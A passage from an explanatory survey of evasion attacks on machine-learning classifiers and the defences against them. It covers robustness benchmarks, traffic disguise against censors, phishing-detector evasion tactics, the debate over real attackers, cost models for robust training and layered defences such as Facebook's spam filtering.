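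Even this set can make a defence look stronger than it is. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) proposed an add-on that removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. The removal step is flat near the average, which hides part of the gradient. Later attackers used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the gradient. The table gives RobustBench's figures for accuracy under attack.

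| Network | Without the add-on | With it, standard attacks | With it, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, leading entry | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, leading entry | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the add-on seemed to improve the network, but under the adapted attack the network did slightly worse with it than without it. Bunzel still cites the uncorrected figure, 75.28%, as the best result for CIFAR-10.

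Newer defences nevertheless fare better than those of 2017. Adapted attacks have lowered the figures for three of the top ten CIFAR-10 entries by 0.4 to 3.1 points, but have brought none of them close to zero. Further down the list, a 2020 defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Most of the surviving entries rely on adversarial training, so a large gain from an add-on deserves some suspicion until other researchers have tried to break it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports a gain of 4.99 points for one network.

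### Features that are costly to change

The defender can often choose which features the classifier uses. Some features are harder to manipulate because the attacker has to give up something to change them, such as money, speed or the function of the malware. Protected attributes in an access system are an extreme case, because the requester can't edit them at all.

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how much such a choice helps. It studied censors whose classifier guesses which application a person is using from only the sizes, directions and timing of the first 30 packets of an encrypted connection. Software at both ends of a tunnel tried to make blocked traffic look like traffic from one particular permitted application. The software could enlarge or delay packets, but couldn't shrink them, send them early or reverse their direction.

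The table shows how often the disguise worked on one collection of traffic. The F1 score measures how well the classifier performs on undisguised traffic. It combines the share of each application's connections that the classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right.

| What the classifier uses | F1 score | Successful disguises |
|---|---|---|
| 30 packets, all features | 97.2% | 82.4% |
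| 50 packets, all features | 98.8% | 43.6% |
| 100 packets, all features | 97.7% | 26.1% |
| 30 packets, direction and timing | 62.1% | 42.3% |
| 30 packets, direction only | 41.5% | 2.74% |

Using only direction almost eliminates the disguise's effect, but it also makes the classifier too inaccurate to be of much use. Watching for longer looks far better, but the software altered only the first 30 packets in that test. An evader who knew that the censor was watching 100 packets could alter all of them, though this would add more data and delay. The 26.1% therefore isn't the result of an adaptive attack.

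All these success rates are upper limits, because the software had access to all 30 packets before it altered the first one. When it processed the traffic packet by packet, as in a live connection, disguises succeeded 33.2% of the time on the same collection and 5.6% on mobile traffic.

A censor might also compare several kinds of evidence. The disguise didn't change the opening message that sets up encryption, and that message can reveal which program sent it. A connection would look suspicious if its packet sizes matched a video service but its opening message came from another program. Wu and colleagues mention this weakness but didn't test it.

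### Scores that can't fall, and standard forms

Many evasions work by adding harmless content, such as innocent words in spam or code copied from ordinary apps. A monotone classifier prevents this because adding content can't lower its score. For a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, this means no weight is negative.

In the earlier example of the school's game filter, a racing game got past the threshold of 3.5 because its author added a map and a help page, which both had negative weights. A monotone version of the filter sets these weights to zero. The game then scores at least 5 whatever its author adds, so the school blocks it.

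This change hurts harmless apps with the same features. A geography quiz with animation, scorekeeping, a map, location access and a help page scored 3 before and passed, but now scores 7. The filter no longer counts any evidence that an app is harmless, so the school must either block more good apps or raise the threshold and let more games through.

The features also have to be monotone. An attacker can lower the share of external links on a phishing page by adding internal ones, but this doesn't lower the number of external links. A monotone score doesn't help if the attacker can remove or disguise the incriminating content, for example by encrypting it.

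Input normalisation removes some disguises by converting each input to a standard form before classification. A spam filter might remove invisible characters and treat "fr-ee" and "free" as the same word. If two messages have the same standard form, they get the same score, so an attacker gains nothing by switching between them. However, the conversion also loses information. A filter that turns every digit into a similar-looking letter would catch some respelled words but also garble order numbers.

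Normalisation gives a guarantee only when it removes the attacker's change completely. Blurring an image gives no such guarantee, because two slightly different pictures usually still differ afterwards. Two of the ten methods that Carlini and Wagner defeated used blurring or randomised processing.

### Drift and late labels

A classifier can also get worse without anyone attacking it. Shops change their prices, companies redesign their login pages and criminals try new frauds, so the inputs gradually become less like the training data. Researchers call this drift. Retraining on recent examples is the usual remedy, but the defender first has to find out which examples were malicious.

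Suppose a bank learns about fraud six weeks late, when customers dispute payments on their statements. A model trained on current data would catch 95% of fraud, but that rate drops by one percentage point for every week its newest data is out of date.

| Delay before labels arrive | Retraining | Detection rate between retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | every four weeks | 89% falling to 85% |
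| Six weeks | every week | 89% falling to 88% |
| One week | every four weeks | 94% falling to 90% |

Getting labels sooner helps more here than retraining four times as often. The bank could have staff investigate a sample of recent payments, though that costs money. The sample should include payments that the model classifies as safe, because otherwise the bank may never learn about fraud that nobody disputes. The bank often can't tell whether the payments it refused were legitimate, and if it trains on its own past decisions, the new model learns the old one's mistakes. Frequent retraining on incoming data also gives attackers more chances to poison that data.

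### Four rounds of retraining

Wu and colleagues tested what happens when the evader and the censor both keep adapting. In each round, the evader trained new software against a substitute for the current classifier. The censor then trained a new classifier on the original traffic and an equal amount of disguised traffic from that round, all correctly labeled.

| Times the censor had retrained | Successful disguises | Reduction in that round |
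|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | – |
| 1 | 62.8% | 19.6 points |
| 2 | 52.4% | 10.4 points |
| 3 | 46.8% | 5.6 points |
| 4 | 43.5% | 3.3 points |

Each reduction is a little over half the size of the one before. If this pattern continued, the success rate would level off at about 40%, though four rounds are too few to be confident of that. Retraining worked much better against two earlier, less flexible attacks, whose success rates fell from about 60% to about 17%.

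The censor in this experiment had the advantage of receiving correctly labelled examples of the latest disguises, which a real one might get late or not at all. But the evader had the unrealistic advantage of seeing all 30 packets in advance. The censor also kept disguised traffic only from the latest round, and a larger collection might have helped it. The experiment shows diminishing returns under these conditions, but they could set in at a quite different level on a live network.

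### The case for no dedicated defence

Some researchers doubt that network intrusion detectors need adversarial training. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of small neural networks on one collection of network traffic. They varied the number of layers, the number of features and the function each unit applies to its input, then attacked the networks with three gradient-based methods.

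Networks with fewer layers were harder to mislead. Cutting the number of features from 123 to 30 also helped, but at some attack strengths a further cut to 12 made the networks more vulnerable, probably because each remaining feature then mattered more. The best configuration had one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU, a function that outputs zero for every negative input. It reached an F1 score of 99.5% on ordinary traffic after 8 seconds of training.

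elShehaby and Matrawy compared this network with adversarially trained networks that had four or five hidden layers and all the features. When the attacker could change each standardised feature by half a standard deviation, attacks on the simple network succeeded less than 30% of the time. They succeeded more than 50% of the time on the deeper ReLU networks and almost always on those with other functions.

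The comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't show that adversarial training is useless. A fairer test would also train the small network on attacked inputs. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the benefit of ReLU to gradient masking (hidden gradients). All three attacks relied on the gradient, so part of the apparent robustness might disappear under an attack that doesn't. Removing unnecessary features is easier to justify, because it leaves the attacker fewer things to change and reduced accuracy only slightly here.

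They argue on practical grounds that outsiders can't see the gradients of a company's intrusion detector and usually can't query it, so an expensive defence against gradient attacks brings little benefit. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade such a detector. That is a good reason to spend the money elsewhere first. But they expect real attackers to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model, and they didn't test their network against such changes.

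## Whether evasion succeeds against a whole deployed system

A phisher whose email gets past a classifier hasn't earned anything yet. Other filters may still stop the email, the recipient may not believe it, and the bank may ask for a code before anyone can use a stolen password. For an attack to pay, an input that misleads the classifier has to exist and still do its job. It then has to get past every other check and every suspicious person, and bring in more than it costs. A simple estimate for an email campaign is

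profit = N × w × P × H × V − C

Here N is the number of emails, w is the share that still work after the attacker's changes, and P is the share of those that get past all the filters. H is the share of delivered emails that fool their recipients, V is what each victim is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of the campaign. Suppose a phisher spends $100 on 10,000 working emails, 2% of delivered emails fool their recipients, and each victim brings in $30. The phisher loses $40 if 1% of the emails get through and makes $500 if 10% do.

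### When several filters miss the same emails

Suppose an email provider uses three filters in a row. Tested separately, they let through 50%, 20% and 10% of phishing emails. Together, they could let through either 1% or 10%, depending only on how their mistakes overlap. The table follows 1,000 phishing emails through the filters.

| Which emails the filters miss | Left after filter 1 | Left after filter 2 | Left after filter 3 |
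|---|---|---|---|
| Each filter's misses are independent of the others' | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Each filter misses only emails that the one before it also misses | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| The first two filters never miss the same email | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The three separate rates show only that the whole system's pass rate is between 0% and 10%. Multiplying them to get 1% is valid only if the filters fail independently. In the second row, the first two filters add no protection, because the third would have stopped everything they stop. The provider can detect this overlap by testing the third filter on emails that have already passed the other two. It lets through 10% of those emails in the first row and 50% in the second.

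Filters tend to fail together if they check the same part of the email or were trained on the same examples, just as an input made for one model often misleads another. Attackers also cause joint failures by choosing what to send. If one email template in 100 gets past all three filters, a phisher who finds it can send it 10,000 times. Every copy will get through until the provider reacts, even though a template picked at random would have only a 1% chance.

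Filters that use different evidence, such as the wording of an email and the history of its sender, are less likely to miss the same attacks. But their false alarms also overlap less, so together they block more legitimate emails. If each of three filters wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate emails, together they block about 3% when their errors are independent, but only 1% when they all block the same emails.

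A phishing page has to get past two classifiers in the Google detector that Miao et al. (2023) examined. The second classifier helps more when it catches more of the phishing pages that the first one misses.

An extra processing step doesn't necessarily make a system harder to attack. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin et al. (2023) studied the steps that prepare an input for a model, such as resizing a picture. Attacks that ignored these steps wasted many queries. But the researchers needed only a few hundred queries to identify the steps, and attacks that accounted for them did as well as attacks on the model alone.

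### How Facebook filters spam

Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter as a series of layers, all of which a spammer has to get past. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that send many queries to learn how the filter responds. Every layer combines trained models with other techniques. Deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, but few events reach it. The final decision draws on several layers and isn't immediate.

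Running the simplest checks first reduces computation. If the early layers settle 99 of every 100 events, a compute-intensive model has to process only 10,000 in a million. The delay also makes each query less informative. A spammer whose post disappears some time later can't easily tell which layer caught it, or whether the wording, the link or the account led to its removal.

Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 from leading security conferences, and 78 of the 88 considered only deep learning. Facebook uses deep learning mainly in a layer of its detection system that few events reach. Apruzzese and colleagues still consider the papers' findings significant, and they note that researchers can rarely test a complete system and would find it hard to build a realistic copy.

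### Nine thousand uncertain pages

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a phishing detector that a well-known security company was using. In July 2022 alone, the detector was "uncertain" about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The pages' scores were close to the decision boundary, so experts had to sort them by hand.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe a detector of this kind at a company they call Sigma. It compares a page's appearance with the websites of well-known brands. If the page is identical to one of them, the detector treats it as genuine. Otherwise, a high-confidence match means the page is imitating the brand, and a low-confidence match means it probably belongs to another business. Pages in between go into a queue for security staff.

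The vast majority of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They could have confused it whether or not the phishers had tried to. The researchers then examined a small subset of the others and published screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages. (Vassilev and colleagues say these came from 4,600 uncertain pages, so the researchers may have searched only part of the month's total.)

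PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* lists the tactics in what appears to be the same case. It is a copy of a record from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI.

| What changed | Tactics, with the count for each |
|---|---|
| Company name | restyled (25), left out (16) |
| Logo | blurred (23), missing (13), replaced by another (12), stretched (11) |
| Parts hidden | by cropping (20), by masking (3) |
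| Rest of the page | several forms or images (10), patterned background (8), disguised login (6) |

The counts add up to 147, so if they describe the 100 pages, some pages combined several tactics. None of these tactics requires a gradient, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that such techniques are decades old. But the list is partly guesswork, because a blurry logo, for example, could simply be a bad copy. Yuan and colleagues, who used some of the 100 pages in their user study, say they can't be sure which changes the real attackers made.

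Later papers describe the 9,000 pages in stronger terms. Yuan and colleagues call them false negatives, and Draganovic and colleagues call them "evasions". Both terms suggest that the pages got through, which an uncertain score doesn't establish. According to PromptRiskDB, the pages evaded the model that compares appearances, but other parts of the system identified them as phishing. At Sigma, by contrast, users had seen the pages in the sample, according to Draganovic and colleagues. Even if all 9,000 pages had reached users, calculating a miss rate would require the total number of phishing pages. The miss rate would be 9% if the total were 100,000, but only 0.09% if it were 10 million.

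A change that lowers a page's score can also make the victim suspicious, as typos did in the user study. Most of the pages Sigma supplied were so badly made that Draganovic and colleagues thought most people would suspect something.

Other pages were very close copies. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people 18 phishing pages of varying quality and two genuine ones, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a web page of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. The researchers had put the most convincing pages first to avoid raising suspicion, which probably raised the ratings of later pages too. Some participants may also have agreed just because they recognised the imitated brand. The ratings therefore suggest that good copies can fool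 people, but they don't show how many would have entered a password.

### Tricks in email and phishing kits

Some attackers prepare a separate trick for each check. IRONSCALES, an email security company, describes a campaign that used a hijacked 24-year-old web domain, so the emails passed the standard checks on the sender's domain. The attackers showed the imitated company's logo as an image and left the brand name out of the text, where a filter could have found it. They also added invisible characters to the subject line and the sender's name. To persuade the recipient, the email claimed that a renewal payment had failed and gave a two-day deadline.

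Filters that check the sender, the text and the subject line use different evidence, and in ordinary mail their mistakes might be nearly independent. An attacker who designs one email to get past all three removes that independence. This is only one campaign, described by a company that sells protection against such attacks, so it doesn't show how often the combination works.

Software can also automate simple tricks. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation* describes phishing kits that let attackers vary a page's layout, background, logo and colours almost without limit. One kit changes the page title every time the page loads, and encodes the login form's text for the browser to decode. A phisher with such a kit can produce many variants without knowing anything about the detector. Identity checks can also face ready-made attacks, as the test of Google's selfie sign-in showed.

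### The dispute over real attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. In 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy took a similar view of network intrusion, partly because the features of network traffic depend heavily on one another.

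*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) recommends that most companies not build a robust model. It compares the expected cost of errors with and without one, assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model makes no more errors on attacked inputs than on others. If every error costs the same, the two models break even when z = A × p, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth building only if it is at least 94.05% accurate.

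A successful attack often costs more than an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan. Someone who gets one by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster may have already moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, solving their equation for z gives

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a robust model can give up before it stops being worthwhile, for A = 95%.

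| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

Bunzel found that robust models for CIFAR-10 lose 7.9 points of accuracy on average. If 1% of inputs are attacks, a loss of that size would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did about nine times as much harm as an ordinary error. This estimate favors robust models, because even the best ones still misclassify many attacked images, and it leaves out the computation needed for training. Raff and colleagues say that training a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, though ten-step adversarial training takes only about 11 times as much.

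However, the share of attacks isn't fixed. If criminals learn that a lender's model is easy to mislead, more of them will try. With equal costs, a tenfold rise in attacks makes it worth giving up ten times as much accuracy. So a company that sees few attacks on its present model can't assume it would still see as few if criminals found a reliable trick.

The lack of recorded incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful evasion raises no alarm. A phishing detector's queue contains pages with middling scores, so a page optimised to get a very low score wouldn't have been among the 9,000. For an incident to reach a public database, someone has to notice it, work out the cause and report it. If one evasion in 200 were reported this way, there would still be a 61% chance of finding no reports after 100 evasions.

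Companies may not be well placed to notice such attacks. Raff and colleagues cite a sample of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models, and other studies in which most practitioners knew nothing about adversarial machine learning. We therefore can't infer from the absence of reports whether hidden attacks are happening. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

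*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used the gradient to choose which values to change, then tried various combinations. Trying more combinations at each step made the attack more effective, but with diminishing returns. The paper suggests that an attacker without the gradient could instead make random changes and keep the best ones. This was a researchers' test, so it isn't evidence that malware authors do the same.

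Such searches could become cheaper if language models take over some of the expert's work. A lower cost can make an attack worthwhile even if it is no better at evading detection. The email campaign that lost $40 would make $10 if its cost fell from $100 to $50.

Tests on realistic targets suggest that attacks are often less effective than the headline results in research papers, some of which report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu et al. (2025) attacked cloud services directly and found that such attacks worked less well there. They attribute the difference to common mistakes in earlier tests. In experiments by Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), easy and realistic changes to phishing pages reduced detectors' performance by 3–10%. For some detectors, the most realistic attacks had no statistically significant effect. But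 even a small reduction can be worthwhile for a phisher if the changes take almost no effort.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Outsiders generally either could query a model and see its outputs or had no access to it. All six types of attack in the survey, including evasion, were relevant to some of the systems. But research on black-box evasion often assumed more queries than an outsider could make in practice. Grosse and colleagues still see a need for defences, because some attacks need few queries.

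The survey therefore gives each side some support, because it shows that many published attacks assume too much access and that others remain possible. It is less useful for judging how common attacks are, because the comparison is based on who could reach the models and data. The participants were also volunteers, recruited largely through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and 70 completed only part of the questionnaire.

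There is good evidence that simple tactics are often enough to confuse a phishing detector, but much less that real attackers never search systematically for ways to evade one. A company can usually postpone expensive protection against gradient-based attacks, but it shouldn't assume that its classifier will work just because attackers are unsophisticated. A blurry logo can cause the same mistake as a calculated perturbation, and the rest of the system has to handle both.

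### When the classifier fails

Human reviewers can correct a classifier's mistakes, but only on the items they see. Suppose a detector gives 600 of 1,000 phishing pages a high score, 300 a medium score and 100 a low score. It blocks the first group, sends the second to reviewers and lets the third through. If the reviewers catch 90% of the pages they see, 130 pages get through, and even if they caught every one, 100 would. A phisher who alters a page so that its score drops from medium to low avoids both the software and the reviewers.

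The company could also have reviewers check a random sample of low-scoring pages. If one in 1,000 of these is phishing, they would look at about 1,000 pages to find one. The sample would be too small to protect many people directly, but it could reveal a type of evasion that reviewers never see in the queue.

Review also takes time. If a page stays online while it waits in the queue, the decision comes too late for its first visitors, though it can still protect later ones. According to Draganovic and colleagues, Sigma uses pages its staff have checked to develop better detectors, so one failure can help prevent similar ones.

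Other measures make the attack less profitable without improving the classifier. In a talk reported by Facebook (2015), Jonathan Gross, one of its engineering managers, said that attackers abandon spam campaigns that don't make money. The company raised their costs by making developer accounts scarce and asking for more verification, and reduced their income by detecting spam sooner. Gross also said that changing the product often works better than building a spam classifier.

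The next table applies such measures to the phishing campaign in which 10% of the emails get through. The effects are invented.

| Measure | Victims | Income | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $600 | $100 | $500 |
| The provider deletes the emails after an hour, when half the victims have responded | 10 | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| Accounts for sending email are scarce | 20 | $600 | $700 | −$100 |
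| A stolen password is worth only $4, because logging in also needs a code | 20 | $80 | $100 | −$20 |

In the last two rows, as many emails get through as before, but a phisher who expects these results won't start the campaign. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly say the goal of a defence is to make attacks harder, since any attack can succeed with enough resources. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common.

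Raising costs does little to stop an attacker who wants a particular victim. If one company's secrets are worth $1 million to the attacker, an extra $600 for sending accounts won't matter, and a 1% chance of getting past every layer may be enough. The company therefore has to limit the damage one mistake can do. For example, it can require a second employee to approve large payments, or give each account access only to the files its owner needs. These limits still work after an email has gotten past every filter and fooled the person who read it. They also slow down honest work, because the second employee has to approve genuine payments too.
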